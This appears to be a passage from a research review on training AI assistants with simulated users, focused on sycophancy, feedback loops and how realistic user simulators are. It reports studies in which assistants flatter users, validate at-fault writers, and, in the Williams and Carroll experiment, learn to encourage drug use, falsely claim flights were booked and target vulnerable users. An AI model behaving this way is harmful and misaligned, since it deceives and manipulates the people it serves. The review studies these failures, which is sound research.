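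Training on replies alone worked surprisingly well. Human raters accepted 90% of the replies from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way. It won 40% of comparisons against models trained on the same replies with the requests included, where 50% would mean equal quality. The main weakness was following detailed instructions. When a user asked for keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons, a Llama model trained this way put them before the question and used commas.

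An and colleagues also added refusals that explained the safety rule behind them, again without the requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused many dangerous requests, almost as often as models trained on requests and refusals together, and both refused harmless requests at similar rates. This is the closest that any of the three studies comes to testing a trait, and it shows that an assistant can acquire at least one without seeing any user turns. User turns can still matter for character, however. These refusals included the reasons for refusing, whereas in the experiments that Marks and colleagues describe, what the insecure code implied about the assistant depended on the user's request.

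## Do simulated conversations make sycophancy feed on itself?

A trait that an assistant picks up from simulated users could grow stronger if the same model, or its successor, also plays the users. Sycophancy is an obvious candidate because both the user and the assistant can be sycophantic.

Sycophancy could feed on itself in two ways. Within a conversation, one speaker's flattery can increase the other's at the next turn, and the effect ends with the conversation. Across training rounds, a model's sycophantic output can become training data for the next model, so the effect stays in the weights. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, because two models can escalate their flattery in a conversation that nobody trains on, and training can make a model more sycophantic even if neither speaker escalates within a conversation.

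### People and their simulated doubles

The most detailed evidence on the loop within a conversation comes from *PRISM-X* (2026), in which Kirk, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment twice, once with people and once with simulations of them. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier for PRISM, the dataset that Naous and colleagues used to test UserLM. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was plain Llama 3.1 8B. Two were versions of it fine-tuned on the PRISM ratings, one using everyone's ratings pooled together and the other adding a component for each individual. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt. The participants discussed four subjects with each model: anything they liked, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. After each subject they ranked the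 four models.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile of their demographics, values and wishes for AI. In one condition it only read the person's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other it received the same instructions as the person, held its own conversations and ranked those.

The simulations predicted the group's preferences well. Their estimates of the four models' appeal correlated at 0.98 or more with the estimates from people, and the simulations that held their own conversations ranked the models in the same order. The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. Kendall's τ in the table is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

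| Source of the ranking | Picks the person's favourite | Kendall's τ with the person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The same person's ratings on a 100-point scale | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Some of the error came from the order of the models in GPT-4o's input, which was unrelated to their replies. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best only 7.2% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias largely cancels out in the group result but not in any one person's.

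The simulated users also talked differently. GPT-5.4 scored both groups from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the model | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the model as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal values and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Reciting their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

Nine out of ten human conversations got the lowest possible score for sycophancy. People wrote informally, in fragments and with mistakes, while simulated users wrote polished, wordy messages. The simulated conversations tended to be about long-running debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Conversations also varied much less between simulated users than between real ones, especially when the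 subject was emotional wellbeing.

Over whole conversations, the models' replies were also 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated users than with people. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to what the simulated users said and how they said it. One possible cause is the recited profiles. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured inappropriate agreement, meaning validating a claim that calls for correction or doubt. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

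### What one turn does to the next

A higher average doesn't show that the speakers were driving each other up. To test for that, Kirk and colleagues used a cross-lagged regression, which predicts each speaker's score from the other's latest message and from the speaker's own previous one. Including the speaker's own previous score helps to separate a reaction from a habit. If $U_t$ is the sycophancy of the user's message in round $t$ and $M_t$ that of the model's reply, the two equations are

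$$U_t = a_U + b\,M_{t-1} + c\,U_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = a_M + d\,U_t + e\,M_{t-1}.$$

They fitted these to conversations between the two fine-tuned models and users who wrote at least three messages. The version here leaves out small adjustments for each participant and for which model was replying.

| Quantity | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| User's starting level, $a_U$ | 0.90 | 2.39 |
| Effect of the model's last reply on the user, $b$ | 0.057 | 0.057 |
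| Carry-over from the user's last message, $c$ | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Model's starting level, $a_M$ | 1.33 | 1.88 |
| Effect of the user's message on the reply, $d$ | 0.151 | −0.084 |
| Carry-over from the model's last reply, $e$ | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Surprisingly, $d$ changed sign between people and simulated users. The model's reply tended to be more sycophantic when a person's message was more sycophantic, but less sycophantic when a simulated user's message was more sycophantic. The models' effect on users was the same in both cases.

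Suppose the user's last message scored 1 and the model's last reply scored 2. The simulated user's next message should score 2.39 + 0.057 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 2.77. The model's reply to that message should score 1.88 − 0.084 × 2.77 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.15. The table continues for one more round.

| Message | With a person | With a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| User, first round | 1.18 | 2.77 |
| Model, first round | 2.29 | 2.15 |
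| User, second round | 1.23 | 3.26 |
| Model, second round | 2.41 | 2.14 |

The simulated user becomes much more sycophantic, but only 0.11 of the 2.77 points comes from the model's previous reply. Most of the rest comes from the simulator's starting level, which would be the same with any conversation partner.

A model could start at a higher level of sycophancy with simulated users and still flatter them a little less each time they gushed, so high sycophancy is compatible with a damping response. In these equations, however, the damping outweighs the higher start. If the conversations continued, the replies would settle at about 2.5 with people and 2.1 with simulations, whereas over whole conversations the models scored 0.41 points higher with simulations. The two results come from different data, since the whole-conversation scores cover all four models and the equations cover only two.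 A grader that reads an entire conversation might also give the model a higher score because the user is so effusive. The evidence that simulated users make models more sycophantic is therefore weaker than the evidence that simulated users are sycophantic themselves.

Sycophancy does not keep escalating in either the human or the simulated conversations. Kirk and colleagues call it "mutually reinforcing" in the human conversations because each side's sycophancy raises the other's, but the effect is very weak. If a person's message scores one point higher, the reply scores 0.151 higher, and that raises the person's next message by 0.151 × 0.057, or less than 0.01.

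These are also correlations, so a subject that invites agreement could raise both speakers' scores without either influencing the other. Because so few people flattered the models, the human figures depend on a small minority of conversations.

Kirk and colleagues don't explain the negative effect. It may occur because a simulated user who has already agreed and thanked the model gives it nothing to agree with, whereas a person who flatters a model may also be stating a view. Similarly, friendliness spread in both directions between people and models, but the simulated users stayed friendly whatever the model did, and the model became slightly less friendly in response.

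### Two models left to talk

In *PRISM-X*, the two speakers were different models, and one had the task of imitating a person. The effects might be stronger when neither model has a task or when both are copies of the same model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects, in which one model argued for a proposition and the other against it. The researchers converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, subtracted the average for its subject, and compared where the debates ended.

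When a model debated a copy of itself, the debates tended to end in a region characteristic of that model. Runs with different random seeds ended in comparable places, and so did discussions where neither copy had a side to defend. The study's score for how well these regions separate is weaker evidence. Every model scores above 1, but the formula guarantees this because it divides a distance by the model's own spread, and that distance already includes the spread. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

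Flattery also passed between different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 elicited the most flattery from their partners. This could matter for training because CollabLLM used GPT-4o mini as its simulated user, though a model may flatter less as a customer than in a debate. Some models were easier to influence than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

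Opinions didn't escalate in the same way. In the discussions without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposition. So a conversation between copies can exaggerate a model's manner without exaggerating its opinions.

The attractor study cites a 2024 experiment by Li and others in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. Such drift needn't involve flattery, and Lu and colleagues later measured it along the Assistant Axis.

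In the best-known case, two copies of a model express a great deal of appreciation for each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes conversations in which the copies could talk about anything. In one, a copy starts by saying it is excited to connect with another AI and asking what its partner's experience is like. By the end, the copies are exchanging rows of spiral emojis and lines such as "All gratitude in one spiral". Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, has seen it in other Claude models, and says it emerged without intentional training.

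Anthropic counted emojis in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but a single conversation contained 2,725, about nine tenths of the total. Conversations often included spiritual themes but rarely escalated this far.

Even in automated tests that gave Claude a specific role or job, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one interaction, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

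One proposed explanation, repeated in the attractor study, is that each copy reflects a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. Asterisk's interviewer likewise described the conversations as some sort of feedback loop. That is plausible, but each copy might instead become more mystical as a conversation goes on, whatever the other writes, and the transcripts and emoji counts can't distinguish the two explanations. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* became more sycophantic largely on their own. A regression like Kirk and colleagues' could separate the explanations, as could an experiment that replaced one copy's messages with neutral ones halfway through.

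### How preference training amplifies agreement

Conversations like these affect later models only if developers train on them or on someone's judgement of them. Preference training can amplify sycophancy even when every user and rater is human. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens.

They consider a user who holds a false belief and a model that sometimes agrees with it and sometimes corrects it. In the idealised version of the training, the probability of each reply changes in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training pursues reward. If $p$ is the share of replies that agree before training and $p'$ the share afterwards, then

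$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average among the corrections.

Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing reply earns half a point more reward than every correction, and $\beta$ is 1. Training then raises the odds of agreement by 65%, and the share of replies that agree grows to 41%. If agreement earned half a point less than correction, the share would fall to 21%. With the original reward, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would agree 1.6% of the time after training. This kind of training acts on a tendency the model already has, and the reward determines whether that tendency grows or shrinks.

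The reward comes from people's choices between replies. The usual reward model works with log-odds, so a few strong rejections of agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth. They favour agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward would favour correction.

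Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They also had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. With more replies to choose from, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

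In Kirk and colleagues' study, the two models fine-tuned on real people's ratings scored half a point higher on sycophancy than the other two. Among replies similar in length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy raised people's rating of a model by 2.25 points out of 100, and the odds that they ranked it first by 18%. Kirk and colleagues describe simulated users' preference for sycophancy as similar to real people's, but their appendix puts the increase in odds at about 32% for simulations that held their own conversations.

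Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta give reasons not to blame human raters in general. In three large collections of human choices, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But the collections differed sharply on mistaken moral and interpersonal claims. There, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, whose users rate replies to their own messages, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose designers sought annotators with diverse values.

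Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played down those values. They chose these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

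Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person holds the belief the reply is responding to. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the problem could extend to simulated users that both write the messages and supply the reward.

### Training on simulated approval

In an early demonstration of the effects of simulated approval, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative feedback from simulated users, most of them played by the same Llama model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In each round, the latest assistant talked with the users, and the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback became training data for the next assistant.

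The researchers created simulated users who would approve of harmful responses. Some wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. Others wanted a flight and couldn't see that the booking software had failed. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging the drug use and saying the flight was booked. When only 2% of users in the therapy scenario rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved well with everyone else.

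The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mixture, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of making them.

This experiment changed the training, so it shows that such feedback can produce an assistant like this. It doesn't show how common that feedback is, because the researchers wrote the users' tastes into the simulation.

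Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied those tastes in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They used RLVER, a method for training empathetic assistants in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional reaction. Of RLVER's 500 user profiles, 24.6% describe users who secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the share of such users set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

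The original model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they had done nothing wrong. After training without validation-seekers, the figure was 34% to 36%. According to one judge model, it rose by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. According to another, it rose by about 4.

The assistant hadn't become worse at recognising fault. Zhang and colleagues separated its ability to tell the two groups of writers apart, $d'$, from its reluctance to endorse anyone, $c$:

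$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the share of blameless writers that the model endorses, $F$ is the share of at-fault writers it endorses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The original model had $H$ = 61% and $F$ = 34%, so $d'$ was about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46, which means the model endorsed everyone more readily, and if anything raised $d'$ slightly. With $d'$ unchanged, that drop in $c$ would take $H$ to about 77% and $F$ to about 52%.

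Asking for honesty barely helped. The share of at-fault writers the model endorsed rose by 11 points when they asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't ask. The trained models looked normal on standard tests of sycophancy.

These assistants weren't told what each simulated user wanted. When Zhang and colleagues stated the user's goal during training, the assistant mostly learned to endorse users who asked for validation, much as Williams and colleagues' assistant singled out the 2% of users. Most real users don't state such a goal, so in practice the more likely outcome may be an assistant that endorses everyone more readily.

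Zhang and colleagues also replaced the user's emotional reaction with a separate judge model's rating of the whole conversation. The judge wasn't told what the user wanted, but the effect shrank by only about a quarter, probably because the conversation still showed how pleased the user seemed. A separate judge therefore isn't enough to remove the simulated users' influence.

This is strong evidence that the mix of simulated users can change how sycophantic an assistant becomes. The main results come from one model and one simulator, with one to three training runs for each mix. Sycophancy rose similarly in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, but it also rose by 6 points in one of that model's runs without validation-seekers.

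### When the loop across training rounds would settle

None of these experiments includes a feedback loop, in which the pressure toward sycophancy in one round depends on how sycophantic the previous model was. Williams and colleagues trained over several rounds, but the simulated users' tastes stayed the same, and the assistant grew more extreme because it kept adapting to the same reward. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, applying the same half-point advantage to each new model would raise agreement from 30% to 41%, then 54%, then 66%, even though no model's sycophancy had affected the next round's reward.

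As an illustration, let $s_n$ be the sycophancy of the $n$th model above some acceptable level:

$$s_{n+1} = b + g\,s_n.$$

Each round adds $b$ regardless of the previous model's excess, for example because raters like agreement. Each unit of excess in one model also adds $g$, the gain, to the next model's excess. If $g$ is between 0 and 1, the excess settles at $b/(1-g)$. With $b$ = 0.2 and $g$ = 0.5, an excess that starts at 0 rises to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, and levels off at 0.4. With $g$ = 1.2, it rises to 0.2, 0.44, 0.73 and 1.07, and keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it.

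None of the studies described here measures $g$, and it isn't clear whether any other study does. Kirk and colleagues say they demonstrated a feedback loop in post-training, but they trained for only one round, using ratings of other companies' models. Their results show that people reward sycophancy and that training on people's ratings increases it, which is evidence about $b$.

Even the sign of some contributions to $g$ is uncertain. If developers train on the assistant's replies to simulated users, a more sycophantic simulator might make those replies slightly less sycophantic, as it did in *PRISM-X*. But if the simulated user also supplies the reward, a more sycophantic simulator would probably be easier to please, which would make the replies more sycophantic. Using new conversations with real people in each round should reduce $g$, because they don't come from the previous model. Starting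 each new assistant from the same pre-trained model, instead of from the last assistant, should also reduce $g$.

Measuring the gain would take at least three rounds. In each, researchers could have the latest assistant play both speakers, train a fresh copy of the same base model on the transcripts, and test it on posts like those from Reddit. A parallel series would follow the same steps but always use the first assistant as the simulated user. If sycophancy rose further in the first series than in the second, the difference would come from the growing sycophancy of the model playing the user.

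### Simulated opinions that reduce sycophancy

Artificial user turns can also reduce sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used them to teach Google's Flan-PaLM models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who believes it. Ordinary instruction tuning had made these models more sycophantic. The 8-billion-parameter version repeated users' opinions 26% more often than the same model before instruction tuning.

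A program generated the new user turns from a template. In one, a 69-year-old professor of linguistics disagrees that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment and asks whether the model agrees with the claim. In the training answer, the model agrees with the claim. The claims came from 17 public datasets with known answers, and the program chose at random whether the invented user was right.

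The researchers removed every claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was attached. They reasoned that a model that doesn't know the answer can't learn that the answer is independent of the user's view, and may instead learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. They mixed five parts of the remaining data with one part ordinary instruction data and trained for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes for the smallest model.

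After this training, the models repeated users' opinions on questions with no correct answer 4.7% to 10% less often. The larger ones also stopped agreeing with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user claimed to believe them, although the training had included no arithmetic. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues think it had passed the filter by guessing which claims were true. One of the 62-billion-parameter models behaved erratically when trained without the filter and was almost always right when trained with it.

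This experiment changed the training and showed that artificial users don't have to make an assistant sycophantic. The training worked because the invented users were often wrong and the training answers corrected them. But Wei and colleagues tested only single questions with two possible answers, and a model that rejects a wrong sum may still give in to an upset person over several turns.

Later work has developed the idea in different ways. Wang (2024), in *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures*, reports that synthetic data made a model more accurate and less sycophantic, but the test had only 100 true-or-false questions. Cheung and Yang extend the approach to emotional conversations by pairing less agreeable users with warm but steady replies. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They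 prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model this way. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against that detector might learn to agree in ways it misses.

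## What do assistants learn about people from simulated users?

An assistant that trains with simulated users also picks up expectations about people, though not necessarily as explicit beliefs. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever replies worked with the simulated users, and those replies may not work with people who respond differently.

A predictable simulator lets the assistant practise only a few kinds of conversation. Suppose a simulator effectively responds in two ways, by accepting the answer or asking for one more detail, while people respond in ten, including changing the subject, misreading the answer and complaining about its length. Over four responses, the simulator can produce 16 sequences and people 10,000. The assistant might practise the 16 sequences thousands of times and never encounter most of the others.

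Simulators also overuse questions and polite expressions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in conversations with AI agents. The simulated users asked a question in 18.8% of their turns, versus 9.8% for people, and used polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2%, versus 19.9%. Nigerian participants asked questions in only 4.3% of turns, so even a simulator that matched the human average would represent some groups poorly.

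Simulated users sometimes reject false beliefs that real users hold. In one conversation in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), the user argues that a black hole always evaporates before anything can fall into it, and the assistant agrees that an outside observer never sees an object cross. The real user then repeats the argument. A simulator playing the same user instead objects that the argument fails because the infinite crossing time is an artefact of the coordinate system. Training on simulated conversations like this would prepare an assistant for people who correct their own mistakes, but it also needs practice with people who don't.

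### One assistant and four simulators

Suh and colleagues tested how much the simulator matters by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with four different simulators. All four came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Everything else stayed the same, including the judge models that supplied the reward.

The first simulator was a plain role-play using CollabLLM's instructions. The second began with a real person's opening message from WildChat and role-played the rest. The third did the same but also took on a randomly chosen persona. One persona is impatient and answers clarifying questions with "just guess", one types carelessly, and one asks things the assistant can't know, such as what a colleague would think. The fourth was a user model trained on 268,636 WildChat conversations in much the same way as UserLM, and it also started from a real opening message.

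The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against the starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
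| Trained with the user model, against the starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the user model, against trained with plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Overall, people therefore could not detect a difference from training with the role-played user. They often described the assistant trained with the user model as personal and natural, and the one trained with the role-played user as stiff and full of bullet points. People who wanted short responses sometimes found those from the assistant trained with the user model too long.

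This is some of the best evidence on simulated users, because the experiment changed only the simulator and people judged the result, but it has three weaknesses. The two simulators in the human study also differed in their opening messages, which were real for one and invented for the other. Both assistants replied to the same shared conversation, so the study can't show how well either would steer a conversation of its own. Each assistant came from a single training run, and the intervals don't include the variation between runs.

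The result for role-play also conflicts with the CollabLLM study, in which people preferred an assistant trained with a role-played simulator. Suh and colleagues borrowed that study's instructions and its three kinds of writing task, so these probably don't explain the different results. CollabLLM's assistant was larger, was trained partly on GPT-4o's replies, and was rewarded partly for producing a particular document, any of which might have helped it with real users.

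### Real requests, maths and coding

Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators using WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant read a real conversation and wrote the next reply. Three judge models that had played no part in the training then checked the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against the starting model |
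|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained user model | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Most of the improvement among the role-played simulators came from the real opening message. Adding personas helped less, and in a direct comparison the version with personas won only 51.0% of the time, which could be chance. The trained user model won 60.0% of comparisons against the role-played version that used the same real openings, so its later messages must have mattered too.

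The researchers found the same order with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. WildBench somewhat favours the trained user model because both draw on WildChat and hence on similar people, but the writing study doesn't have this problem.

The benefit depended on the task. The assistant trained with the user model met more of the requirements than the one trained with plain role-play in creative writing (by 12.9 percentage points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). In maths and coding, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because maths and coding tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends on solving the problem rather than on handling the user. Their other measurements fit this explanation, as the assistant improved most over the starting model in neutrality and cultural sensitivity, detail and clarity, but not in numerical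 accuracy or code correctness.

Another possible reason for the missing gap in coding is that simulated programmers are more realistic. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators compared real and simulated users in coding sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that simulated users differed more from real ones in writing than in coding. If this explanation is right, coding assistants may lose little by training with role-played users.

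### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

In experiments by Suh and colleagues, using a stronger model for the persona simulator made little difference to the assistant's win rate. With newer Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants beat the starting model 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% before the change. With trained user models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%.

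The researchers suspect that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger user model imitates real messages more closely. The larger user models did predict real users' messages better, but almost all of the gain came from the last increase in size, from 14 to 32 billion parameters. With only one training run at each size as well, it is too early to assume a steady trend.

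Next, the researchers paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One of these was a second user model trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The scores below come from the training judges and are converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Simulator in the test | Starting model | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the user model |
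|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained user model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| User model from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with plain role-play did almost the best with its own simulator, but was by far the worst of the trained assistants with either user model. The assistant trained with the user model did best with every simulator, including those not used in its training. Its advantage over an assistant trained with role-play after a real opening grew as conversations with the user model went on, because the later messages were harder to handle. Its success with the later conversations also eases the worry that a user model trained on old logs prepares an assistant only for people who talk to old chatbots.

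Suh and colleagues propose this kind of test as a cheap substitute for a human study. The test ranked the assistants correctly but exaggerated how much the role-play training had helped. The assistant trained this way scored 12 points higher than the starting model when tested with the unfamiliar user model, yet people liked the two equally. Part of the gain may come from learning what the judges score highly, since the same judges had supplied its reward.

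An assistant can also learn from real users without a simulator. The researchers trained one to write the next reply in real WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored only that reply. On WildBench, it beat all three assistants trained with role-play and roughly tied with the assistant trained with the user model, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation. In conversations with the five simulators, the assistant trained with the user model scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Exposure to what real people write may therefore account for most of the benefit, with the simulated interaction adding a little. No human study has compared the two methods.

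### Whose habits a trained user model teaches

A user model trained on conversation logs represents the people in those logs. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes user models trained on different collections of conversations, all given the same intents and the same assistant to talk to. A classifier trained only on the real conversations identified which of two collections a user model came from 59.3% to 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant that trains with one of these user models learns about the users in that collection, who may not resemble the assistant's own users.

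The user model can also become less realistic during training. As the assistant changes, it leads conversations into situations that never occurred in the logs, so the user model has no real examples to imitate. Suh and colleagues warn that the assistant could then learn to exploit the user model's mistakes. They suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and simulating only a few turns, though this would give the assistant less practice at choices whose benefits come later.

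The experiments all used English text and assistants of at most 3 billion parameters. The results might differ for larger models, which may already be better at predicting how people behave and so benefit less from a realistic simulator.

In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), people and simulated users carried out tasks in interactive worlds with an assistant that could see what they were doing. The people worked largely in silence, while the simulated users spoke much more often. Of the simulated users' remarks, 23.8% described what they were about to do, compared with 1.3% of the people's. An assistant trained with these simulated users might come to rely on descriptions that real users rarely provide.

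### Asking a model to write the user's next message

The experiments above infer what assistants have learned about people from how well they serve them. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar and colleagues instead examined the user turns that a model writes. The model first answered a question. The software then opened a user turn, and the same model continued with no instruction to act as a user. A judge model decided whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. The judge agreed with human annotators 90.5% of the time.

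In one successful case, GLM-4.7 wrote a concise cover letter and a long one for a job at Google. Then, writing as the user, it replied, "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further." In a typical failure, Qwen3.5-27B correctly worked out how many arm-wrestling matches a man had lost, then, as the user, repeated the problem word for word.

The researchers tested 11 open models, eight of them from the Qwen3.5 family. The table shows five of those on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, while sampling at a temperature of 1 picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

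| Model size (parameters) | Correct answers | Genuine follow-ups, greedy | Genuine follow-ups, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 2 billion | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Larger models solved far more problems but were no more likely to write a follow-up under greedy decoding. The two follow-up columns are consistent with each other. If a model has a 78% chance of repeating the question and a 22% chance of reacting to the answer, greedy decoding will generally produce the repetition every time, while sampling will produce a reaction about a fifth of the time.

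Other model families failed differently. The gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's answer in the user's turn, and GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes there. Sampling didn't always help. The larger gpt-oss model reached only 0.1% on the maths problems, although the smaller one reached 47% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Shekkizhar and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen with CollabLLM's method, expanding 200 hard maths problems into about 5,000 multi-turn examples. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, with the user's turns masked, and another by reinforcement learning. The table shows maths accuracy and the share of genuine follow-ups on three sets of prompts that weren't in the training data.

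| Measure | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups after instruction-following tasks | 1.0% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Follow-ups after science questions | 2.0% | 46.0% | 9.1% |
| Follow-ups in health conversations | 36.7% | 54.4% | 46.5% |
| Correct answers to school maths problems | 62.9% | 40.3% | 67.4% |

The experiment varied the training and used only the assistant's words as targets, so the result is causal evidence that training a model as the assistant can change the user turns it writes. But the model may have learned only that conversations usually continue after the first answer, and nothing about people from the simulated users. Comparing it with a version trained on the same problems as single questions and answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

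### Knowledge of people or an unfamiliar format

The same doubt applies to the whole test. Many assistants never practise writing user turns during fine-tuning because the loss on those turns is masked. If most of their training examples also contain only one question and one answer, the most likely text in a user turn is a new task. A model could then know how a person would react and still not write that reaction in the user turn.

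Several results suggest that the models could already react to an answer, but that an ordinary finished answer didn't prompt them to. The 2-billion-parameter model wrote many more follow-ups in health conversations than after test questions, even before the extra training. When the researchers cut off the end of GLM-4.7's answers to maths problems, its rate of follow-ups rose from 1% to 55%, with requests such as "Complete your answer."

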